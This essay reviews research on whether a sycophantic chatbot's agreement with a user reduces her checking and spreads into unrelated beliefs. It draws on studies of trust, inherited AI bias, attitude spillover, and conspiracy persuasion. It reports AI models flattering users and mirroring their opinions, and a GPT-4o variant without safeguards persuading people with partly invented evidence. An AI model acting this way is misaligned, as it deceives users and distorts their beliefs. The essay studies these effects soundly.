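*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) directly recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil for plant biodiversity. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, press a web search button or use any other source, while a browser extension logged the pages they opened. The researchers randomly gave some people a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which presented the same answers with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!"

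Most people either always checked or never did. For all six questions, 82 people opened ordinary websites, and 63 people never opened one, leaving only 54 whose behaviour varied. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and trust predicted this better than anything else in the analysis. Whether the chatbot's answer was actually right made no detectable difference. (The search button and the visible tracking probably encouraged checking, so the share of people who never check may be higher at home.)

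The warm style had no detectable effect on checking, but the estimate is very imprecise. The margin of error extends from a 90% cut in a person's odds of opening a website to a tripling of them. The researchers also adjusted for trust, which they measured only after the task. If the warm chatbot had made people trust chatbots more and therefore check less, this adjustment would have removed that drop from the style's measured effect.

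Warmth did seem to affect which answers people accepted. By the study's estimates, a typical participant accepted a wrong answer about 53% of the time if the chatbot was warm and 35% if it was neutral (p = 0.030). The evidence is fairly weak, since the effect across right and wrong answers together wasn't significant, and people with the warm chatbot didn't get significantly fewer questions right. Still, it suggests that a chatbot's manner might make people more likely to accept its mistakes even if they check just as much. For example, someone could look up the answer, find conflicting sources, and side with the friendly chatbot.

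More visits to ordinary websites didn't predict more correct answers either. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which search results tend to mislead, so this is weak evidence about checking in general. Still, Ruth could check less without losing much if she would only have found a confidently written article making the same mistake.

Other evidence on trust and checking is less direct. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who use AI at work. Respondents with more trust in the AI's abilities put less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities put in more. A survey can't establish whether trust made people careless, because people may also relax over easy tasks, on which they have good reason to trust the AI.

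At least one trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were simply adopting AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. However, the doctors could examine their patients and form their own opinion, while Ruth can't examine the housing market in a comparable way.

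### How much confidence carries over

A chatbot's agreement with Ruth about her sister can make her less careful about rent control only if her confidence in the chatbot carries over to the new subject. Biswas and colleagues measured how much confidence carries over between tasks. They had 240 Americans do three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next round right.

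The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. In the main analysis, about 3 of every 10 extra points people gave the AI after one task carried over to the next (about 4 in a simpler analysis).

Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right, and is as sure of this as if she had already seen ten of its answers. One wrong answer should lower her estimate to about 64%, but at half the rate it would fall only to about 67%. Undeserved confidence therefore fades slowly even when people see the AI's mistakes, and Ruth is unlikely to see any on rent control.

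Suppose the chatbot's agreement about her sister raised Ruth's estimate of its accuracy by 20 points. If 35% of the increase carried over from each topic to the next, her estimate would still be 7 points higher when she asked about rent control, and 2 to 3 points higher if she then asked about the vaccine. A 7-point increase wouldn't change her behaviour much. In this experiment, it would raise a person's chance of letting the AI answer from 50% to about 53%.

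The 20 points are invented, because Biswas and colleagues varied how accurate the AI was and never had it agree with anyone. The 35% carry-over may also be too high, because some people trust machines more than others do and will rate an AI highly on every task even if nothing carries over between tasks. Each extra point of general trust in automation, on a five-point scale, was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher, and the researchers didn't adjust for this trait when they estimated the carry-over. When they compared each person's ratings only with that person's own average, the carry-over fell to 4% and was no longer statistically significant. The 4% is probably too low, because this method tends to underestimate carry-over when people change task only a few times, and each person here did so only twice.

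A fairer test uses the AI's actual accuracy, which depended on the random order of the tasks and not on anyone's personality. When the AI was 90% accurate on a task rather than 30%, people's starting estimate on the next task was about 5 points higher. How much carried over depends on how far their beliefs had moved by the end of the earlier task. If the accurate AI left them 18 points more confident than the inaccurate one, about 30% carried over. If it left them 40 points more confident, only about 13% did, and Ruth's 20 points would shrink to fewer than 3.

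Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. This seems too strict for someone who knows little about an AI, because the people who made it good at one task may well have made it good at others. It's harder to defend a user who becomes more confident in an AI on unrelated tasks because it told her she was right about her sister.

### Trust that changes with the task

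A small study appears to contradict the idea that users have one general level of trust in an assistant. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files and send email. Their average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 on a five-point scale for four of the tasks, such as finding a payment deadline and comparing internship offers. It was 3.10 for the fifth, an email to a professor, which the agent sent without showing the student first. The students' wish to approve the agent's actions was 4.65 for the email and no higher than 2.85 for any other task.

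But their wish to check the results by hand didn't differ significantly between tasks. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a general idea of how competent an AI is while deciding separately how much control to give it on each task. This would reconcile their results with those of Biswas and colleagues, but 20 people are too few to establish it. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email's low rating could be partly due to when it came.

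The students were wary of an action they couldn't undo and somebody else would see. They gave their highest trust rating to the internship recommendation, which they could ignore. Ruth is also asking only for advice, about rent control and the vaccine, so she might never feel the caution the students showed over the email.

A bad experience with one system can make people warier of others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Manoli and colleagues found that people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AIs in general, and that people generalised this way more about AIs than about humans.

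Neither finding shows that a good experience spreads in the same way. The carry-over that Biswas and colleagues measured could come mostly from people put off by the AI's poor grammar. This would resemble Bonomi's result with political speakers, who lost influence through disagreement but gained little through agreement. An agreeable chatbot could still benefit by not giving people a bad experience. If Ruth's chatbot had told her something about her sister that she knew was false, she might have checked its next answer more carefully.

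### Mistakes that outlast the AI

Following an AI's bad advice can also change how people judge things after the AI stops advising them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people look for an invented disease in images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the other half it was the reverse. Some participants also saw an AI's suggestion with each image. The AI was right about most images but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light.

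In the second of three experiments, which had 199 participants, people using the AI misjudged 35% of these images, compared with 6% for people working alone. The AI users also made errors more often as the task went on, which suggests that they were looking less carefully. After the researchers removed the AI, the people who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the other group.

The researchers then added five new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. On average, people who had used the AI classified 2.91 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for the rest. The difference was larger in the third experiment, where the averages were 3.72 and 2.65.

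In the third experiment, already knowing the task also did little to help people. One group first classified 40 images alone and got only 7% of the difficult ones wrong, but this rose to 37% once the AI was switched on. About four in five participants across the experiment said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased. Participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. When the AI disagreed, they switched 32.7% of the time. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation as one way to reduce over-reliance, but the AI in this experiment still influenced participants considerably after they had decided first.

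Both studies measured the bias within only one kind of task. It carried over to new tissue images, but the researchers didn't test whether people who had picked up a mistake about tissue became worse at judging something else. If Ruth accepted an answer on rent control that ignored existing tenants, she might ignore them again when another city proposed a cap, even without consulting the chatbot. These experiments give no reason to expect her view of vaccines to change as well.

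Warnings offer some protection. In a later set of experiments, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people were less likely to adopt the AI's bias when told how often it was wrong than when told how often it was right, although the two figures carried the same information. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but people who received it still made more mistakes with the AI than people who worked without AI.

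### From agreement to less checking

People have little reason to recheck their answer to a question when an assistant agrees with it. Glickman and Sharot's participants changed only 0.3% of their answers when the AI had given the same one. Keeping an answer is sensible if the AI reached it independently, but a sycophantic chatbot takes its answer from the user. Batista and Griffiths call the result a "false sense of verification". Ruth asked for an outside opinion and got one, with reasons, so she may feel that she has tested her view of the quarrel. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Elsweiler and colleagues in which people tended not to fact-check results that fitted their existing beliefs.

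These effects can't by themselves change how much Ruth checks answers about rent control, because she has no view on it for the chatbot to confirm. She would have to check less because of what she now thinks of the chatbot, so it matters whether she has more emotional trust in it or more trust in its competence. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed nearly 3,000 people in China and the United States and found that these were separate dimensions of trust. The carry-over between tasks concerned competence. Agreement may mostly raise emotional trust, since people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt more supported by a sycophantic AI but no better informed. However, other experiments found that people rate advisers who share their opinions as more competent.

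Nobody seems to have tested whether people check a chatbot's answers less after it has agreed with them about something else. The idea that they do combines findings from different studies. People who trust chatbots check them less, and some confidence in an AI's accuracy may carry over between tasks, but those studies didn't vary whether the AI agreed with the user.

Agreement might also make Ruth rely on the chatbot less, by making her more confident in herself. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites 1992 research by Lee and Moray, who found that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in their own ability. Biswas and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiment. Each 10 points of extra belief in the AI went with 21% higher odds of letting it answer, and each 10 points of extra self-confidence went with 14% lower odds. If the chatbot's praise raised both by 10 points,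 the odds would rise by only 4%. If it raised her self-confidence by 12 or 13 points instead of 10, the odds would not change.

But relying on herself isn't the same as checking. Those participants could only choose between their own answer and the AI's, while Ruth could also search for other sources at home. If the chatbot has convinced her that she has good judgment, she may also feel less need to search.

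## When one belief changes, which others move with it?

How much Ruth trusts the chatbot and how often she checks its answers can affect her view of rent control only if she asks it about rent control. But her beliefs are also connected, so the first conversation could change her mind about other things even if she never opened the chatbot again. If she became more certain that she had been right to refuse the loan, she might decide that relatives shouldn't lend each other money, or that her sister had always taken advantage of her.

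### What one belief implies about another

Some of this movement is just consistency. Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that she was right to refuse, and the chatbot's agreement raises this to 85%. She thinks the chance that lending to relatives is usually a mistake is 60% if she was right to refuse and 30% if she was wrong. Before the conversation, her overall estimate of that chance is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. Afterwards it is 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.3, or 55.5%. A 15-point change in one belief has moved the other by 4.5 points.

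More generally,

change in the second belief = change in the first × (chance of the second if the first is true − chance of the second if the first is false).

The part in brackets measures how strongly the two beliefs are linked, and here it is 0.3. For the vaccine it is zero, because the vaccine works equally well whether or not Ruth treated her sister fairly. The effect also shrinks quickly along a chain of weak links. If Ruth's view of family loans has the same 0.3 link to a third belief, that belief moves by 1.35 points, and a fourth belief with the same link to the third moves by only 0.4. This assumes that each belief is connected to the quarrel only through the one before it.

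None of this depends on why Ruth became surer. If the chatbot agreed only to please her, the 4.5-point change is as unjustified as the 15-point change.

What a person can infer from a piece of information also depends on what else they know. The philosopher Joshi illustrates this with an invented murder in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. Mustard wants to convince Peacock that Wadsworth killed Green, which is true. He doesn't tell her that a witness saw Scarlett leaving the house that evening, because he thinks it would mislead her. But Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If she had also known about the sighting, she would have realized that Scarlett was part of Wadsworth's insurance fraud. By leaving it out, Mustard gave her a true belief about the murder but kept her from forming one about the fraud.

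Joshi writes about people who withhold evidence deliberately, but a chatbot that gives only supporting points could have the same effect. Suppose it never mentions that people who keep asking for money are sometimes hiding a serious debt. Ruth knows that her sister has just sold her car. With both pieces of information, she might have realised that her sister was in trouble. Without the first, she could be right about the loan and still miss the trouble her sister is in.

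### A model of how attitudes spread

Psychologists call it lateral attitude change when a message changes someone's attitude towards something other than its subject. Tina Glaser and colleagues proposed a model of it in 2015, and two of them helped to test it in Bohner, Linne and colleagues (2020), *Lateral Attitude Change*. In the model's first step, when something starts to seem better or worse to a person, the feeling spreads automatically to other things she associates with it. In the second step, she considers whether to accept her new reaction to the original thing.

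People accept a message about something by default, and their attitudes to both that thing and related things then change. In the model, this is called generalisation. If they reject the message, their stated opinion of the original thing stays the same, but their attitudes to related things may still change, which is called displacement. Some of the change can also spread through deliberate thinking, when someone works out what a message implies about another issue.

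In Ruth's case, generalisation would mean becoming surer about the loan and also thinking worse of her sister. With displacement, she would tell herself that chatbots always take the user's side and feel no surer about the loan, but she would still think worse of her sister. In that case, recognising the flattery would not have fully protected her, and a researcher who asked only about the loan would find no effect.

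But displacement has been very hard to produce. In a 1997 experiment by Alvaro and Crano, American students read an argument against letting gay people serve in the military, which supposedly came from a minority at their own university. Their views on that question didn't change, but their views on gun control did. Bohner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 180 students in Bielefeld, Germany. Some read five arguments against an unconditional basic income, attributed to either 80% or 20% of the university's students, while a control group read no arguments.

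The minority's arguments were about as persuasive as the majority's, so there was no rejection that could lead to displacement. Earlier attempts had failed in the same way. In one, researchers warned people that information about something had been made up, but it still influenced what they thought of it. If people struggle to disregard information they know is false, Ruth may also struggle to disregard praise she suspects is empty.

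There was no sign of generalisation here either, although the conditions for it were good. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average rating of a basic income was +25 in the control group, −6 after the minority's arguments and −9 after the majority's. But the researchers detected no change in attitudes to longer primary schooling, teaching disabled children in ordinary schools, online supermarkets or quotas for women in senior management. They also used an indirect test, in which the name of a topic flashed up before an unfamiliar Chinese character and people judged whether the character seemed pleasant. This test detected a change for basic income but not for the other topics.

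### Recycling moved, gun control did not

The Bielefeld topics may have been too far from basic income. Cruz (2016), in *Lateral Attitude Change on Environmental Issues*, measured the distance between issues before testing for spillover. Some students sorted issues into groups they thought belonged together. Others estimated how likely they would be to change their mind about one issue if they changed it about another. A statistical method turned each set of answers into a map on which related issues lie close together.

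Cruz then chose four issues at different distances from climate change and measured the attitudes of about 800 Americans. Two weeks later, some of them read a message for or against action on climate change, and the rest read no message. The messages didn't discuss the other issues. The table shows how far each issue lay from climate change on the two maps, how closely attitudes to it correlated with attitudes to climate change, and how much attitudes to it changed on a seven-point scale.

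| Issue | Distance from climate change | Correlation with climate attitudes | Change after message for action | Change after message against action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.65 | +0.18 | −0.16 |
| Vegetarianism | 0.58 / 0.93 | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Gun control | 1.40 / 1.27 | 0.52 | +0.07 | −0.09 |
| Mandatory vaccination | 1.42 / 1.41 | 0.35 | +0.21 | +0.20 |

Only attitudes to recycling depended significantly on which message people had read. Support for vaccination rose by about the same amount after both messages, so neither message explains the rise. A researcher who had tested only the message for action could easily have mistaken that rise for far spillover.

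The gun control row is the most informative. People who wanted action on climate change also tended to want gun control, probably because both views are common on the American left, but changing their minds about the climate did not detectably change their minds about guns. Two opinions can often occur together without either being a reason for the other. If a survey found that people with firm views about lending to relatives also opposed rent control, that wouldn't show that changing the first view would change the second.

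Attitudes to recycling, the topic nearest to climate, also moved only about a third as far as climate attitudes did. Opponents of climate action who read the message in favour moved 0.83 points towards its position on climate and 0.28 on recycling. Supporters who read the message against moved 0.44 points on climate and 0.14 on recycling.

The message had changed those people's minds, whereas Ruth's chatbot agreed with her. Across this experiment and an earlier one with students, four of Cruz's groups read a message that matched their existing view. Only one of them, students who already opposed climate action, showed clear spillover to recycling. After reading the message, they became 1.16 points more opposed to climate action and 0.88 points less favourable to recycling. The group was small, and the result didn't recur in the larger experiment.

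The student experiment also produced two changes on the more distant issues. Supporters of climate action who read a message they agreed with became slightly more favorable to vegetarianism, and opponents who read a message they disagreed with turned against mandatory vaccination. But Cruz checked three distant issues in each of four groups, so a couple of chance results are unsurprising, and neither change appeared in the second experiment.

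Other research fits the same pattern. Bohner and colleagues report that attitude changes have spread between products of the same brand, and between antibiotics and growth hormones in farming, but not from growth hormones to gluten-free diets. Even so, attitude changes don't always spread between closely related topics. In pilot studies, the Bielefeld researchers had found quotas for women to be closely related to basic income on both of their measures, but attitudes to quotas still didn't change.

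### More thought, more spillover

People may also need to think about a subject before a change of mind spreads to their other beliefs. In *Extended Persuasion* (Bustos, Paredes and colleagues, 2025), 213 students listed either good or bad points about the Mediterranean diet, then rated overweight people in what looked like a separate study. Attitudes to the diet predicted attitudes to overweight people among students who had listed many points, but not among those who had listed few.

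That result is fairly weak. Randomly assigning students to list good or bad points had no significant effect on how they rated overweight people. Students who listed many points may also have differed from the rest in other ways. A second experiment, about coffee and chocolate, controlled how much people could think by having them memorise a short or a long number. It also found more indirect change when people had thought more.

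If this is right, spillover through linked beliefs should occur in different people from those affected by reduced checking. Someone who accepts the chatbot's answers without much thought risks adopting its mistakes, whereas a user who spends an hour discussing the quarrel and what it implies about her sister and family is more likely to revise her other beliefs about them.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

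*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best evidence that an AI conversation about one belief can change others. Its two experiments included 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Belief in the theory discussed fell by about 20%, and in the first experiment it was just as low two months later.

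The 774 people in the first experiment also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories other than the one discussed fell by 3.05 points on a 100-point scale among people whose theory the AI had disputed, and rose by 1.64 points in the control group. The gap between the groups was about 4.7 points, a little over a quarter of the 16.8-point gap for the chosen theory. After two months, average belief in the other theories was still 2.46 points below its starting level in the first group.

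The drop was larger, at 9.39 points, for theories people had believed at the start. But belief in those theories also fell by 3.32 points in the control group, probably because people who give a high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time. The difference between the groups was about 6 points right after the conversation and 5.3 points two months later.

This was a real change in beliefs the conversation hadn't covered. Neither greater trust in the AI's answers nor less checking of them can explain it, because the AI gave no answers about the other theories.

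The other theories that Costello and colleagues call "unrelated" all claim that powerful people are doing something and hiding it. Someone who learns that one cover-up didn't happen therefore has some reason to doubt the others. People's ratings of the 15 theories also had an average pairwise correlation of roughly 0.4, estimated from the reported reliability of the whole set. The same calculation gives about 0.05 for the four Bielefeld topics, where changes in belief on one topic didn't spread to the others.

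The AI may also have taught people a way to evaluate theories. It encouraged critical thinking and offered ordinary explanations for suspicious facts, and people could have applied the same approach to other theories without one belief directly affecting another. Neither explanation suggests that the conversation would have changed anyone's opinion of rent control, and the experiment didn't measure opinions on such unrelated topics.

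### New conspiracy theories, and an AI that argued for them

Later experiments found less consistent spillover. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied theories that appeared within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, a conversation with an AI about a person's chosen theory reduced belief in it by about 7 points, compared with a conversation about something else.

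Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, police caught a gunman on his property. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this second incident. The AI had disputed the earlier theory with some of them, and this group had about half the comparison group's odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. For example, if half of the comparison group believed this, about a third of the people in the other group would too.

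After Kirk's death, the researchers instead asked about a shooting at a church in Michigan. Among 872 people who returned about a month after the original conversation, those who had received the debunking scored only 0.46 points lower than the rest on a 100-point scale of belief in conspiracy theories about the church shooting, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. They scored 3.33 points lower on other popular conspiracy theories, but that difference was barely statistically significant. It shrank to 2.34 points and lost significance once the researchers adjusted for who had come back.

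The results may differ because a second attempt on Trump resembles the first more than a church shooting resembles the killing of an activist. But the church shooting also attracted less conspiracy thinking to begin with, which left less to reduce. The Trump study was also smaller, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance only for the Kirk study, so the church result deserves more weight than it might first appear.

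Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, which argued either for or against the theory. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. Belief in conspiracy theories that hadn't come up in the conversation moved in the same direction.

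That analysis was exploratory, and the experiment had no group that discussed a neutral topic. In the 2024 experiment, the control group's belief in the 15 theories rose slightly without any persuasion, so some of the rise here may have happened anyway. But that drift would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

This is closer to Ruth's situation than the debunking experiments, because the AI argued for a theory people already half believed. They found it more collaborative than the AI that argued against the theory, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Still, the AI persuaded them with what looked like evidence, some of it invented. When the researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments in a later experiment, belief rose by an average of only 4.6 points.

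The researchers also had a second AI correct the false claims afterwards, which lowered belief in the chosen theory to below its starting level. They measured general conspiracy beliefs before this correction but not after it, so it isn't clear whether those beliefs also fell. Similarly, Ruth might make up with her sister, admit that she had been too harsh, and still hold the opinions about lending to relatives that she formed while she was sure she was right.

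### Why agreement should spread less

The conspiracy experiments worked because the AI offered evidence. In two experiments with 2,193 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the debunking conversation at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, told others that the conversation was a debate, and gave others a single message instead of a conversation. None of these changes made much difference. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy weren't linked to larger changes in belief.

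Ruth's chatbot has little evidence of its own about her sister. It could make general claims, such as that repeated loans often damage relationships, and these might change her other views about lending. Being told "You were right to refuse" gives her much less to apply to other questions.

Agreement also has less room to raise a belief than debunking has to lower one. The people in the 2024 debunking experiments all began at 50 or higher, so their belief could fall by 50 points or more. If Ruth is already 85% sure that she was right, the chatbot can add at most 15 points. With a link of 0.3, that would move a closely related belief by no more than 4.5 points, and an ordinary conversation would probably move it by less. Experiments on how agreement affects belief in the flattered claim itself often found small effects, or found effects only in comparison with a chatbot that disagreed.

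This may be why Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in blame for the other person after a sycophantic chat. Blame is about as closely related to the flattered claim as a belief can be, so less related beliefs are unlikely to change in this way.

### Which of Ruth's beliefs could move

Ruth's opinions about her sister are the most likely to change. She might reinterpret the first two requests for money, which she hadn't minded at the time, or become less willing to believe her sister's explanation for the third. Next are her beliefs about family duty, such as whether adult siblings owe each other financial help, or whether she should pay part of her mother's care costs if her brother says he can't afford his share.

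How far the change spreads may depend on the reason the chatbot gives. Telling Ruth she was right because adults are responsible for their own finances gives her a lesson that applies to many more people than telling her she was right because her sister had broken earlier promises to repay her. Cruz describes attitudes as a hierarchy in which general ones shape specific ones, and a principle about all adults is near the top.

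The change could even reach Ruth's view of rent control. She might move from thinking that her sister should manage her own money to thinking that people in general should, and then to having less sympathy for tenants who can't afford a rent increase. If each of those two steps had a strength of 0.3, a 15-point rise in her certainty about the loan would lower her support for rent control by just over 1 point. Her belief about the vaccine shouldn't move even that much, since her sister's finances have no bearing on whether the vaccine works.

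## Whose framing would an agreeable AI spread?

If taking Ruth's side about her sister makes her trust the chatbot more or check it less, which way her view of rent control moves will depend on what the chatbot tells her about it. One objection is that an agreeable chatbot will tell her what she already thinks. A tenant who wants a rent cap would hear mostly good things about caps, and her landlord would hear mostly bad things from the same model. Both would become surer of their original opinions without adopting any new ones from the chatbot. The effects might even cancel out across a population, as in Batista and Griffiths' proof, where sycophantic evidence made individuals surer but left the average belief unchanged.

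This objection works when the user has shown a view on the question. But Ruth has said nothing about rent control, so the chatbot has no opinion to agree with. Its answer still has to put some considerations first and leave others out, and those choices will come from the model's defaults.

### How far models mirror someone who takes a side

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, most of them about politics, philosophy or the economy. Another AI model played the user, who agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In half of the five-turn conversations, the user kept asking for the model's opinion, and in the other half the user debated the claim without asking. A judge model then recorded which side the final reply took.

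The researchers counted a model as mirroring on a claim if it ended up agreeing with the claim when the user agreed and disagreeing when the user disagreed. The median model did this on 50% of claims when the user asked for its opinion, and on 79% when the user argued. In the debates, Llama 4 Maverick mirrored on 95% of claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8%, so mirroring isn't inevitable in language models.

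Models also change their positions in conversations with real people. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 Americans each considered one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some of them debated it with GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose their views. By the end, the model's position had moved an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale, or 1.48 points if it also had the participant's profile and earlier answers. It usually moved closer to neutral without switching to the participant's side. A personal story shifted the model's position about as often as a reasoned argument did (40% and 41% of the time). Ruth might therefore get a more sympathetic answer on rent control just by mentioning what her landlord did, without knowing any economics.

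Participants' own opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after they debated the ordinary chatbot and 0.93 after they debated the personalised one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these opinions barely shifted, but their comparison is with a group who read a single written statement against their view, and whose opinions changed by 0.75 points on average. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from that group, so the debate added little to what a written argument did, though opinions still changed. The measure also ignores direction, so it counts people who became more committed to their original view as well as people who moved towards the opposing one.

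### What models tell someone who hasn't taken a side

The undecided user in Nogueira and colleagues' debates is the closest match to Ruth. By the end of the conversations with this user, the models had taken a side in 438 of the 494 combinations of model and claim, and had stayed neutral in 55. Six of the 38 claims concerned settled science, such as the shape of the Earth, where one side is correct. Even if every model took a side on all six, the models took a side in at least 86% of the remaining combinations.

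A model can mirror its users and still have an opinion to pass on, which answers much of the objection. Averaged over the 13 models, mirroring occurred on 69% of claims in the debates, and the models took a side when the user was undecided in 89% of cases. These two groups must overlap, so in at least 57% of the combinations of model and claim, the same model matched the opinion of users who had one and supplied an opinion to a user who had none.

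The opinions that models gave undecided users weren't very firm. The researchers took 200 cases in which a model had leaned one way for an undecided user, then had a simulated user argue the other side. The strongest arguer, Claude Opus 4.6, got the model to switch sides in 71% of them, and the weakest did so in 59%. This makes little difference to someone like Ruth, who has no case to argue.

It matters more that the undecided user was rather pushy, pressing the model over five turns to weigh the arguments and identify the side with better evidence. In a sample of these debates, the models took a side in only about 8% of their first replies, so if Ruth asks just one question about rent control, she will probably get an answer that covers both sides. Some of the leanings may also have been due to chance. When the researchers ran the same conversations twice, the verdicts matched only 79%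 of the time. A leaning that changes from one conversation to the next would move users in different directions instead of all one way.

Models from different companies also lean differently. When the simulated users asked for its opinion, Grok 4.2 tended to oppose decriminalising abortion in Brazil and to support a strict cap on government spending. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 tended to take the opposite position on both. Nogueira and colleagues cite earlier work by Rozado, who gave political questionnaires to 24 assistants and found a consistent left-libertarian lean. However, a questionnaire forces a model to choose an answer even if it would normally give both sides. If agreement does make people more receptive to a chatbot's politics, the result would depend on which chatbot they use. The risk would be greater in a country where nearly everyone used the same chatbot than in one with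 several popular chatbots that leaned in different directions.

None of this involved human users, so it shows what Ruth might hear but not what she would believe afterwards. In the voice study of feminism, however, GPT-4o shifted people's opinions slightly even when it had no assigned position.

### What a chatbot can guess about Ruth

A user can reveal a view without stating it, especially to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages. The researchers then gave these histories to several models to see how the models' answers changed. They distinguished agreement sycophancy, which is flattering or siding with the user, from perspective sycophancy, which is imitating the user's outlook.

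To measure agreement, the researchers used ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it found no fault with that person. Without any history, 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro were sycophantic, compared with 36% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% from GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then added a short profile summarizing the student's history, similar to what commercial chatbots store as memory. The rates rose by roughly 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

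Some models became more agreeable even when the researchers gave them unrelated, computer-generated conversations that contained nothing about the student. The rate rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, for example. So part of the effect doesn't depend on the model having information about the user.

Imitation worked differently. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including healthcare, immigration and taxes. This tests framing well because the model has to choose which policy to describe. The students then rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics, on a four-point scale. Having the student's history made no significant difference unless the model could work out the student's politics from it. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model guessed those politics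 very accurately than when it made no guess.

Public discussion of this study has mostly been about imitation. Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, quotes Jain's warning about "an echo chamber that you can't escape". The combination of results is more interesting in Ruth's case, because a chatbot that remembers her quarrel may become more agreeable about her personal life without learning her views on housing. It would then take her side on the next family problem but still give its default answer on rent control, and far spillover requires both.

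A chatbot might also guess wrongly. The students rated the models' guesses from very accurate to very inaccurate, and the researchers fitted a straight line through those ratings, which implies that a bad guess moves an explanation further from the user's views. If the chatbot took Ruth's firmness about money as a sign that she is conservative, and so gave her an answer that leans against rent control, she would be reading a slant meant for somebody else, with no way of knowing that it came from a guess about her. This part of the study is small, with only 38 students and two models, and Jain and colleagues didn't test whether any of the explanations changed what the students believed.

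### Slanted help with writing

Experiments with writing assistants show that people can adopt a model's slant. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some had help from an assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's position.

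Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this with two more large experiments, which they first described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* and published in March 2026. In total, 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Again, people's views afterwards were closer to the AI's. Most didn't notice the bias, and Scientific American reports that they also tended not to notice any change in their own thinking.

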